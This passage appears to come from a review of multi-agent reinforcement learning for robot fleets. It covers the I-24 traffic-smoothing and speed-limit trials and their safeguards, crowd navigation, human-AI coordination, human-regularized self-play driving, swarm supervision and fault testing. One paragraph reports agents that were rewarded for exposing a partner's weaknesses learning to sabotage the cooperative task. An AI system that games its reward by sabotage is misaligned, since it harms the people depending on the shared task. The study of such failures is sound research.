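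Lichtlé and colleagues tested the policy on six other recorded drives, with 200 vehicles in each simulation. When the policy controlled 4% of the cars and simulated drivers could change lanes, average miles per gallon rose by 6.1 to 15.4%, depending on the drive. The largest gain, equivalent to about 13% less fuel per mile, came from the drive with the most stop-and-go traffic. On that drive, however, the controlled cars reduced the number of vehicles getting through by 5%.

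### Learned settings for ordinary cruise control

The fleet of Nissan Rogues used a different version, which controlled the car only through its adaptive cruise control. This factory-installed system holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead. The policy set the maximum speed and one of three following distances (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). It received data on whether there was a car within about 80 m ahead, but not the distance to that car. The cruise control still measured that distance and controlled how hard the car braked, while a person steered. This arrangement allowed the consortium to equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

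Jang and colleagues give the final reward as

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄P,

where the four weights *c* are constants and v_target is the speed planner's target. No term directly penalizes a collision. On the road, safety depended on the cruise control and the driver, as well as on the limits that the engineers put on the policy's commands.

One of those limits kept the requested speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average over the previous second. At an average of 50 mph, the policy could request only 35 to 55 mph. The software then restricted every request to between 20 and 73 mph. These limits prevented sudden jumps, but a bad policy could still slow a car to 20 mph on an open motorway by repeatedly requesting the lowest permitted speed.

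In earlier simulations of free-flowing traffic, a policy trained for congestion improved fuel economy by 25 to 29%, but it reduced the average speed from about 72 mph to 52 mph with one version of the speed planner and 47 mph with another. Driving that slowly could endanger people approaching from behind. The consortium therefore used this policy only below 60 mph and switched to a second learned policy above that speed.

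Jang and colleagues also compared the learned policies with hand-written controllers in simulation. At a bottleneck, the learned low-speed policy improved fuel economy by up to 8.2%, compared with 4.9% for the best hand-written version. In traffic with a strong wave, the learned policy improved it by about 23% and the hand-written one by about 15%. During the road test, the consortium ran another controller on a separate group of Toyotas. CSL@Vanderbilt's *Smoothing Methods* also lists a 2025 paper by Amaury Hayat on a hand-written controller that damped waves in dense traffic with one automated car. The learned policies' success therefore does not show that smoothing traffic requires learning.

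### Five mornings in November

More than 60 researchers took part in the experiment, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The consortium trained 170 drivers and had up to 100 of them on the road at once. They drove back and forth on two routes of about 7 miles each, generally between 6:30 and 9:30 a.m. The learned policies operated mainly westbound, towards Nashville.

| Day | Main fleet | Small test group | Problems listed |
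|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars with ordinary adaptive cruise control | 5 cars with learned policies | Delayed commands and missing speed targets |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars with learned policies | None |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with learned policies | 10 cars | Speed planner offline for about 10 minutes; some eastbound cars identified as westbound |
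| Thursday | More than 80 cars with learned policies | 10 cars | Speed planner slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 cars with learned policies | None | None |

On Monday, cars in the test group requested 59 mph while completely stopped. The team changed the limits on commands the next day. Engineers also had to replace the original method of detecting a car's direction, which checked whether its latitude was increasing. In standing traffic, small GPS errors could make a westbound car appear to be moving the other way. These faults were in the software around the policy, so training the policy for longer would not have fixed them.

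The cars didn't exchange messages, but they all depended on the same speed planner. Simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues suggest that losing the planner's data would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it. On the drive with the most waves, and without lane changes, fuel economy rose by 16.9% without the planner and by 20.0% with it. But these figures are for the acceleration version, and the fleet's policy had less information about the car ahead.

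### What the roadside cameras recorded

Along a 4.2-mile section of the road, 276 cameras on tall poles tracked vehicles, which gave Jang and colleagues about 600,000 partial paths each morning. They grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption per second was lower among vehicles close behind a controlled car than among those farther back.

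The researchers also measured the spread of speed and acceleration combinations in slower traffic on Friday between 7 and 8 a.m. Their measure, the determinant of a covariance matrix, was 10.23 within 300 m of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 m. The area covered by the spread is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller near the controlled cars, as one would expect if they damped waves.

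The controlled cars were not randomly distributed, so traffic near them may have differed for reasons other than their control, such as the lane, the time or the stretch of road. Average speeds were also lower behind the cars, so fuel consumption per second is a poor measure of savings. For example, a car that burns 1 ml a second at 15 m/s uses 67 ml per kilometre, while one that burns 1.2 ml a second at 20 m/s uses 60 ml per kilometre.

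The fuel figures were estimates calculated from each vehicle's type and movement. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes a test of the project's fuel models with a Toyota RAV4 on a chassis dynamometer, which lets a car drive in place. Such tests can show whether a model is accurate for a particular car, but not whether the controlled cars caused a change in traffic.

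Comparing days doesn't isolate the effect of the learned policies either. Speeds varied less on Friday, when the cars used those policies, than on Monday or Tuesday. But Monday's cars used ordinary adaptive cruise control, which can also affect traffic waves, and Tuesday's weather was bad. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know what the traffic would have done without the controlled cars, and they call their findings preliminary.

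The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, but the published road data do not show whether it succeeded. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) mentions savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This is weak evidence, because the source is a third-party summary of a Berkeley blog post and Jang and colleagues give no percentage for savings on the road. Their 9% figure comes from simulation.

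Jang and colleagues do not say whether there were any crashes during the test. The cars also drove only a short distance. About 13 million of the recorded data points came from the consortium's cars. At the average recording rate and traffic speed, that amounts to roughly 9,000 km on the section with cameras, including Monday's driving with ordinary cruise control. American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, as noted earlier. A fleet that crashed 50 times as often would still drive 9,000 km without a crash more than half the time.

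### Speed limits chosen by a team of signs

The second system on I-24 did use MARL. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its launch on 8 March 2024 along 17 miles of the motorway. Each of the 67 overhead signs is an agent that chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The signs can warn drivers of a jam by lowering the limit in steps, for example from 60 to 50, then 40, then 30 mph.

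Eight signs learned together with MAPPO in simulation, on a seven-mile stretch with a busy entry ramp. They shared one policy. A sign observes the limit chosen by the next sign ahead, as well as the traffic speed and density at its own position and at the sign behind. For density, the sensors measure occupancy, the share of time during which a vehicle is in front of them. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

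- The adaptability term penalizes high limits in congested traffic.
- The safety term encourages signs to lower the limit gradually before a jam.
- The mobility term encourages higher limits when traffic allows them.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. Changing the speed limit therefore has little effect on the simulated traffic, so the policy probably learned more about matching the signs to the traffic than about controlling it. The low figure was cautious because a policy that needed widespread compliance could fail if most drivers ignored the signs. But if many more drivers obeyed, the signs would affect traffic more than they did during training. Zhang and colleagues tested other compliance rates in simulation, along with 34 signs on a 17-mile stretch. They report that traffic moved better, with less variation in speed, than under the road's original,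 conventional algorithm.

### Four limits on what the signs may show

The transport authorities had requirements that the learned policy did not always meet, so Zhang and colleagues added four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action masking | A sign may choose a limit at most 10 mph above that of the next sign ahead | If the next sign has chosen 40, this one may choose 30, 40 or 50 |
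| Speed matching | If the policy chooses 30, or chooses 70 in dense traffic, the software uses the measured traffic speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10 | Traffic moves at 43 mph and the policy chooses 30, so the sign shows 50, provided the next sign has chosen at least 40 |
| Legal maximum | No sign may show more than the local maximum | The policy chooses 70 where the maximum is 55, so the sign shows 55 |
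| Removal of isolated peaks | A single sign may not show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it | Drivers would pass limits of 30, 60 and 50, so the middle sign changes to 30 |

The software starts with the sign farthest along the road and works back against the traffic. When the policy chooses for a sign, its input therefore includes the choice already made for the sign ahead. This fixed order avoids the problem at the doorway, where neither robot could predict what the other would do. After the policy has chosen for every sign, the software applies the legal maximum and then removes isolated peaks.

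Before launch, the team ran the system on live traffic data without posting its choices on the signs. In operation, software at the regional traffic centre checks the speed limits again before the signs show them, and an operator monitors the road. Like the shields described earlier, these safeguards block forbidden actions regardless of what the policy has learned. But they only restrict which speed limits the signs show, and cannot stop a driver from speeding or following too closely.

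The authority wanted posted limits to stay close to actual traffic speeds so that drivers would understand them. Zhang and colleagues note that this speed matching rules out some unusual ways of dissipating traffic waves, which might require limits that seem unnecessarily low to drivers who have not yet reached the jam.

### Ten million decisions

By April 2024, the system had made about 10 million decisions affecting some 8 million trips. With 67 signs and a decision every 30 seconds, it makes about 193,000 decisions a day, so it reaches 10 million in less than eight weeks. Most of these decisions are not independent tests of the policy; for example, a sign that shows 70 mph on an empty road for an hour accounts for 120 nearly identical decisions.

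Zhang and colleagues report that the policy made up to 98% of decisions without an override. The figure depends heavily on the choice of signs and the time of day:

| Decisions taken directly from the policy | All 67 signs | The 57 signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.3% | 93.1% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.3% | 86.6% |

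Leaving out the ten signs with lower legal maximums is reasonable for some purposes. On an empty road, the policy keeps choosing 70 mph for them and the software keeps lowering the speed, which shows little about how the policy handles traffic. The afternoon peak is more informative. Even among the other signs, the safeguards changed about one in seven eastbound decisions then, mostly to match traffic speeds. All these percentages count a masked choice as the policy's own, so they don't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without masking.

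A low override rate means that the policy usually satisfied the rules checked after masking, not that the limits prevented crashes or shortened journeys. Zhang and colleagues found that real traffic data differed more from the simulated data than one real day did from another. They consider the policy robust to this difference because it seldom needed correction. The rarity of corrections is fair evidence that the signs continued to show acceptable limits, but the effect on traffic could still differ from the simulation.

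Zhang and colleagues give no results for crashes or travel times in their paper. They cite a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes and 20% fewer rear-end collisions after variable speed limits were introduced. Those results support variable speed limits in general, but not the use of a learned policy to set them. In July 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the I-24 system was still running and that they planned to examine its effects on safety and traffic.

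### What an uncontrolled trial can show

Both systems ran fixed policies that did not learn on the road, so engineers could test a version beforehand and know that it would not change in response to unusual traffic. Nearby drivers could still adapt, for example by moving into the larger gaps or ignoring limits that often seemed unnecessary.

| | 100-car test | Speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One learning car, then copies in the fleet | Eight signs learning together, then copies on 67 signs |
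| Published period with learned policies | Three mornings for the main fleet | About seven weeks |
| Protection against bad commands | Command limits, factory cruise control and a driver | Four safeguards and the traffic centre |
| Comparison for traffic effects | Distance from a controlled car, and different days | None on the road |
| Random assignment | No | No |
| Published crash comparison | No | No |

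The trials provide good evidence that engineers can connect learned policies to real vehicles and road signs and keep the policies within set limits. They also exposed faults that a simulator would probably have missed, such as the GPS errors. They provide much less evidence about how safe a policy would be acting alone. A driver who brakes in time can prevent a crash that the policy would have caused, so researchers would also need to record how often drivers intervened and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

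A before-and-after comparison of crashes on I-24 would help, but it would need a lot of data. If the road had 100 crashes in the two months before the learned system started and 90 in the two months after, the drop would prove little, because two such counts typically differ by about 14 by chance. Reliably detecting a true reduction of 10% would take about 1,500 crashes in the first period and a second period of similar length. Over that time, roadworks, weather and changes in traffic could also affect the number of crashes.

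Random assignment would deal with much of this. The traffic centre could use the learned policy on some randomly chosen days and the older algorithm on others, then compare speeds, hard braking and eventually crashes. Researchers could turn the cars' learned controllers on and off at random times while keeping the same drivers on the same routes. They would have to leave enough time between changes for jams to clear, because a jam that forms under one controller can last well into the next period.

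## Studies of robot groups with people

Many tests of learned driving policies use recordings of other road users, which follow the same paths whatever the robot does. Other tests use simulated people who react, and a few use real people. The commuters around the test cars on Interstate 24, for example, could brake, change lanes or ignore a speed limit. A policy can do well in one kind of test and badly in another.

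### Recorded people and people who react

Suppose a recording shows one car following another at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 m, and researchers replace the front car with one driven by a learned policy. The policy brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to let a pedestrian cross. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the front car 3.2 seconds later. This collision is a false alarm, because a real driver would have had plenty of time to slow down.

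Suppose a formula now controls the following car and reacts at once. The policy brakes at 8 m/s² for no good reason and stops in 6.3 m. The follower has 16.3 m in which to stop and needs 8.3 m when braking at 6 m/s², so the test records no collision. A person who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 23.3 m and would hit the car.

Recordings can also make a car seem safer than it is, because a recorded pedestrian who waited at the kerb for the original car will still wait for its replacement, even if the replacement drives much faster.

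One partial remedy is to count separately the collisions that the tested car caused. In 2026 work on self-play with human data, Cornelisse and colleagues found that a policy trained by self-play alone collided in 2.7% of scenes with recorded drivers and was at fault in 2.1%. Simulated traffic trained to imitate recordings does not fully solve the problem either, because it often causes false collisions, as *SPACeR* notes. The simulated drivers in *SPACeR* were more reactive and avoided these collisions.

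### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

A robot that treats people as moving obstacles can also be too cautious. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours.

Poor prediction can keep a robot from finding a path among people. If it can predict a person's position three seconds ahead only to within a metre, it has to avoid a large area around each person, and a few people can block a whole room. But better prediction is not enough. If two people walk side by side down the middle of a corridor 2.2 m wide and together take up 1.4 m, they leave 40 cm on each side. An oncoming robot 60 cm wide could not pass, even with a perfect forecast of their present paths. It could pass if both people moved 30 cm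 to the same side, which would leave a gap of 70 cm.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues, in general terms, that a robot that does not expect cooperation will choose a highly evasive manoeuvre even if it knows everyone's exact path. The self-play drivers in Tartu may have had the opposite fault, since they seemed to rely too much on others to give way.

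### A robot in a university cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this explanation with a single wheeled robot at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 m through a cafeteria that usually held five to thirty people. Signs at the doors warned of filming and a robot, but nobody told the customers how to behave. The researchers completed 488 runs over about three months.

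The robot did not use reinforcement learning. Its main planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people together, and treated combinations that brought any two of them too close as unlikely. The robot then took the first step of its path in the most likely combination, and the planner repeated the calculation. Because the people's predicted paths could bend around the robot, the planner could find a route that depended on people making room.

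A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts cooperation, with one known destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts cooperation, with several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

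The threefold difference between the first and last rows is partly because the last planner ran more often when the cafeteria was fairly empty. Its results at each crowd density imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had run in the same mix of densities as the first planner. Cooperation would then still have halved the rate of unsafe runs.

The planner without cooperation tended to creep along the walls, where its movements were not precise enough to avoid collisions. A fourth planner, which only slowed down or stopped for people in front of it, was safe by design but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, even the cooperative planners consistently failed.

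Trautman and colleagues also tried a reciprocal avoidance rule similar to ORCA, although people do not follow such a rule. With noisy measurements of real people, the robot behaved erratically and sometimes did not respond to a person walking straight at it.

The robot's appearance also mattered. Customers hardly noticed the first version, a low base with a laptop and a camera. The researchers then gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. An operator stayed within a few metres for safety, and the researchers say the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, so the results apply to robots that can locate people reliably.

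### What a learned robot expects of a crowd

Reinforcement learning could teach a robot about cooperation without an explicit model of it. In a simulated crowd whose members step aside, a robot that moves forward slowly arrives sooner than one that waits, so training favours moving forward. But what the robot learns depends on how the simulated people behave. It may learn to push through if they always make room. If they instead replay recorded movements, they don't react to the robot, and it may learn that nobody ever makes room.

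Some designs therefore use learning for only part of the task. In *CoMet* (2021), a learned policy guides the robot to its goal and around fixed obstacles, while hand-written rules handle groups of pedestrians. The rules estimate how closely connected the members of each group are, mark the areas where the robot would be likely to freeze, and steer it around them. If the robot can't avoid these areas, it goes through the group with the weakest ties.

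*Frozone* (2020) also steers around areas where freezing is likely, without assuming that people will cooperate. It is designed to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre. The paper says that avoiding freezing entirely in denser crowds is difficult without human cooperation.

### Agents that know only their copies

Self-play creates a different difficulty, because the agent's partners during training have all learned the same habits. This often does little harm in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a misunderstanding hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which an agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner chooses the best reply. The person chooses the other reply, and both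 get 1 point, the worst possible result.

They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recruited 60 people online and gave each person one of three kinds of partner, all trained by reinforcement learning:

- an agent trained by self-play
- an agent trained with a population of other agents
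- an agent trained with a model of human players

The human model was a network trained to imitate recordings of people playing together. Each person played in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly better overall than either of the other agents. It did best in three kitchens, and in the remaining two it did about as well as the better of the other agents.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction for a given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so the agents often collided with them and kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, so it sometimes waited for a soup while the person was filling the other pot.

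People also learned to work around their partners. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why the differences were smaller with real players than with simulated ones. A team can therefore score well even when the person did most of the adapting. In the game, a collision only wastes time, but a robot that waited for a warehouse worker to give way after each collision would be dangerous.

### More varied partners and places

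Carroll and colleagues proposed that training in many different kitchens might make self-play agents less dependent on narrow habits. Later work supported this idea, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined it with more varied partners.

The researchers first trained a set of agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. They saved copies from early, middle and late training to get partners with different levels of skill. A new agent then learned with these partners, whose policies were fixed. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's next action. Without this prediction task, the agent coordinated less well with unfamiliar agents.

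The test with people used two kitchens, and each of the 73 online participants played with six kinds of agent in random order. The new agent scored highest in both kitchens, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained separately in each.

The fifth rival had learned by self-play in many kitchens, so its lower score suggests that training with varied partners has a benefit that training in varied kitchens does not provide. The experiment did not include ordinary self-play in a single kitchen, so it did not measure the improvement over that method. Both this study and the one from 2019 tested learned coordination with people, but they paired each person with a single partner on a screen, so neither tested robots or several agents at once.

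### A small amount of human driving

Driving researchers have tried a more direct remedy, which is to penalise a self-play policy for behaving differently from people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a policy by self-play to minimise

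(1 − λ) × (PPO loss) + λ × Σₐ τ(a) · ln( τ(a)/π(a) ),

where τ(a) is the probability of action *a* according to the imitation network, π(a) is its probability under the policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Even a small penalty can help at the doorway, where the reward does not favour either convention. Suppose that people on the right wait 90% of the time. A right-hand policy that waits 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.14, while one that goes 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.82. With λ = 0.06, the second policy's penalty is larger by about 0.22, which is enough to favour the human convention.

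Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained the policies on 200 traffic scenes and tested them on 10,000 others. They measured how often cars collided when copies of the policy drove every car, and when the policy drove one car and the others followed recorded human driving.

| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% |

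The penalty almost halved collisions with recorded drivers, but the rate remained high. Some of these collisions may have happened because the recorded cars could not react. A policy trained directly against recordings, with the same kind of penalty, collided with recorded drivers less often (11.4%) but with other copies of itself more often (10.3%). Training against recordings seems to prepare a policy specifically for driving among recorded cars.

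In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the approach with far more simulated driving, about 63 years, and varied the amount of human data. The next table shows the results on 10,000 unseen scenes with recorded drivers.

| Human driving used | Collisions caused by the learned car | Departures from the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
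| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Training with 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data helped little further, but the cars left the road about twice as often. The rates of at-fault collisions and of leaving the road add up to 2.7% without human data, 2.1% with 30 minutes and 1.8% with three hours, so the overall improvement was smaller than the drop in collisions.

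The remaining collisions were milder. The share of collisions in which a car's speed changed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars also kept larger gaps and took an average of 6.4 seconds to reach their goals, up from 3.8. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, they still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases.

*SPACeR* uses a much larger model of human traffic as its reference. During training, the model uses the whole scene to score each car's action at each step by how likely a human driver would be to choose it. These individual scores also help with credit assignment. After training, the cars drive without the model. They matched recorded driving more closely than cars trained by self-play alone, but less closely than the best pure imitation model.

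These results make human data a promising addition to self-play. The *Overcooked* experiments show that it can improve cooperation with real people in a game, but in the three driving studies the policies were tested with recordings and simulated drivers, not with real drivers on the road.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest trials of people supervising robot groups came from OFFSET, a programme in which the US military research agency DARPA tested swarms of ground robots and drones at urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two trained commanders from their own team during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders worked in shifts, each supervising the swarm alone.

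A commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building" to groups of robots. Software called a dispatcher could choose suitable robots nearby, and each robot then planned its own path with a conventional search method. Drones with low batteries could arrange replacements. The swarm coordinated using these programmed tactics and planners, not reinforcement learning.

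The researchers estimated workload from measurements of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity, and from a model of visual load. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2% (about 390) indicated overload. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and completed their missions. This is good evidence that the task is possible, but all the estimates came from two people who knew the system well.

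Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, workload rose with the number of ground robots, which often reduced overall performance. She said that drones meet fewer physical barriers, such as kerbs, than ground robots do.

Workload also does not measure how often a person has to intervene. If each of 100 robots needed 30 seconds of help once an hour, the commander would spend 50 minutes of every hour helping them. A supervisor may have a low workload because they have not noticed that a robot is stuck.

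The commanders had no direct view of the robots or the site, and robots lost contact when buildings blocked the radio link. GPS errors made the positions on the display approximate. The exercises involved too many objects to show at once, so the display let commanders hide whole categories. As a result, a commander could keep track of the mission without knowing how close a particular robot was to a wall or a person, and collision avoidance had to work without the commander's help.

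A swarm with one commander may also need other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET swarm, whose team divided the work among five roles. The operator turned plans into orders, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network, investigated errors and could command individual robots. Field staff launched and maintained the robots. A count of human interventions should include the work of all these people.

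A robot group trained by reinforcement learning might be harder to supervise than a programmed one. A commander who orders a programmed search knows roughly what the robots will do next. A learned group may have no named tactics like this, so the commander might find it hard to tell an unusual but useful manoeuvre from a fault.

### People among several robots

Working beside robots is a different task from commanding them. A warehouse picker has to notice the robots, guess where they are going and keep working. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) cites research on how the number of robots affects people's thinking and sense of time, but neither effect shows how much room people give a group of robots or whether they trust it to stop.

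The experiments above cannot show whether people judge or avoid several robots differently from one. The cafeteria had a single robot, each game had a single artificial partner, and the OFFSET commanders worked away from their swarm.

A group of robots is likely to affect people differently than a single robot does. In a corridor 2.5 m wide, a robot 60 cm wide leaves 1.9 m free, but three side by side leave only 70 cm, which almost blocks the way. Also, if a person makes room for a robot 95% of the time and the encounters are independent, the chance of making room for ten robots in a row is only about 60%. A policy that relies on people to give way could therefore fail often with ten robots even if it works well with one.

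None of these studies placed a group of robots trained together by reinforcement learning among untrained members of the public. The 100-car test on Interstate 24 came closest, but its policy was trained with one learning car, and each test car had a driver and factory cruise control. The test measured the surrounding traffic but not other drivers' opinions of the cars.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people to cross the same space with one, three or six robots, which would use a learned policy on some days and written rules on others. Even 1,000 crossings without contact would be compatible with a contact rate of up to 0.3% per crossing. Researchers would learn more by also recording the smallest distances between people and robots, how often people stopped or changed direction, and whether they became less careful as they got used to the robots.

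## Tests with failed robots, lost messages and hostile interference

In most of the tests described so far, every robot worked properly and nearly every message arrived. In fault tests, researchers break something on purpose. When a robot working alone breaks down, only its own task is affected, but in a group, its neighbours may wait for it or steer into it because it no longer moves as their training led them to expect. The guarantees of filters such as the one by Xu and colleagues depend on messages arriving on time, so a lost message can invalidate a guarantee even when every robot still works. Identical robots also usually run copies of one policy, so if one copy handles a situation badly, they all do.

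### Twenty robots and one flaw

Suppose each of twenty robots has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, independently of the others. In a second fleet of twenty, robots never fail individually, but they share a software flaw that has a 1% chance each hour of stopping them all.

| In one hour | Independent faults | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots lost | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one robot fails | 18% | 1% |
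| Chance that five or more fail | About 1 in 730,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all twenty fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

The averages are equal, so a maintenance log that counts only failures per robot wouldn't show the difference between the two fleets. A few spare robots would cover nearly every bad hour in the first fleet but none in the second. If a shared flaw caused only one in a hundred of each robot's failures, the whole fleet would still stop about once in 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous work.

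Robots that share a flawed policy may fail at different times. If the policy can't detect a glass door, the robots hit the door one at a time, and the operator can halt the fleet after the first collision. They fail together only if something triggers the flaw in all of them at once, such as a software update or a change in the weather.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 simulated experiments, some of which tested the effect of sharing a policy. Li and colleagues used MARL to train teams to control robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids, then introduced disturbances. On average, teams whose agents shared one policy scored lower, both with and without disturbances. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy is vulnerable when one agent behaves differently, because it assumes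 all agents behave alike. But sharing helped when the agents were identical. Most robot fleets consist of identical machines, so these results are a weak argument for training each robot separately. Separate policies could also share a flaw that came from the reward or the simulator.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an independent fault in a group of 96 real robots that learned from pooled experience. One robot lost the link to a motion sensor in its base at 11:24. It restarted and was working again by 11:37, and the other robots kept working throughout. The system discards the unfinished episode of any robot that fails, so the others do not learn from it.

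### Drones that drop out

Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, tested what happens when drones fail during a team task. They used MARL to train teams of one to eight simulated drones to collect data from up to 36 ground sensors. In the fault tests, each drone had a fixed probability of failing permanently at every step, but the simulator always kept at least one working. At a probability of 0.002, a drone has an 18% chance of failing within 100 steps.

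| Failure probability per step during training | Success in tests without failures | Success in tests with failures (0.002) | Average time without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.66% | 31.2 s |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 98.92% | 36.2 s |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 32.9 s |

Training with failures brought no consistent benefit, and the policies trained this way took 5 to 16% longer. That difference may be due to chance, because Lamenza and colleagues trained only one policy per setting. Varying the team size between episodes did make the policies robust. A policy trained in teams of one to eight kept a high success rate even when four of its five drones failed at the first step, whereas one trained only in teams of five succeeded much less often as failures became more common.

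This test was easier than a real breakdown because a failed drone immediately vanished from the other drones' observations, and the reward had no penalty for collisions. In a warehouse, a failed robot stays in the aisle, and the others first have to detect the failure.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) deals with drones that fail without signalling it. The drones follow hand-written rules and were not trained by reward. Each drone claims a place in a picture that the swarm forms in the air, and claims fade over time, so those of destroyed drones disappear. In the hardest simulated conditions, the swarm formed the picture in 95% of 240 runs. It could also repair the picture after silently losing half its drones. Methods whose claims never expired did far worse.

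When the radio is unreliable, claims that expire too soon can make working drones lose their places. Suppose a drone renews its claim every second, half of all messages are lost, and a claim expires after three seconds without renewal. The chance of losing three messages in a row is 12.5%, so this would happen often. A longer limit makes this rarer but leaves gaps in the picture for longer after a real failure.

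### Robots that keep moving but act wrongly

A robot with a bad sensor or a damaged motor may keep moving and disrupt the others. Li and colleagues compared small disturbances to all agents with larger disturbances to a single agent. A team's robustness to one kind was a poor predictor of its robustness to the other. Robustness to wrong actions also didn't make teams robust to wrong observations. A fleet that copes with slightly noisy sensors on every robot may therefore fail when one robot's sensor is badly wrong, so engineers need to test both. The study measured reward rather than collisions.

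Li and colleagues also found that teams with higher normal scores coped better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew. Choosing the best training settings for each task raised scores under disturbance by 35% on average and normal scores by 53%, so greater robustness did not reduce normal performance in this study. The main drawback was computing time, which came to about 230,000 hours on graphics processors for the whole study.

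Another defence is to make agents malfunction during training when a malfunction matters most. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two components to ordinary MARL. One chooses which agent will fail and when, and the other controls the faulty agent, either at random or as harmfully as possible. Performance improved by up to 117% in StarCraft scenarios and by up to 21% and 45% in two simpler games, but none of the tests used robots. This training may have helped, where Lamenza and colleagues found no benefit, because the failures came at critical moments and the faulty agents could actively do harm.

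Training against harmful partners can go wrong in cooperative tasks. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found that agents rewarded for exposing a partner's weaknesses learn to sabotage the task. At the doorway from earlier, such an agent would park in the opening, and the other robot would learn nothing useful about sharing the door because it could never get through. Lauffer and colleagues allow an agent to behave only in ways that would be best with some possible partner. A robot that always goes first meets this condition, because going first is the right choice with a partner that always waits. The condition rules out parking in the doorway, which is not the best choice with any partner. This method prepares a team for partners with unfamiliar habits, but it may not prepare them for a broken robot, which can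 behave in ways that wouldn't be best with any partner.

### Late and missing messages

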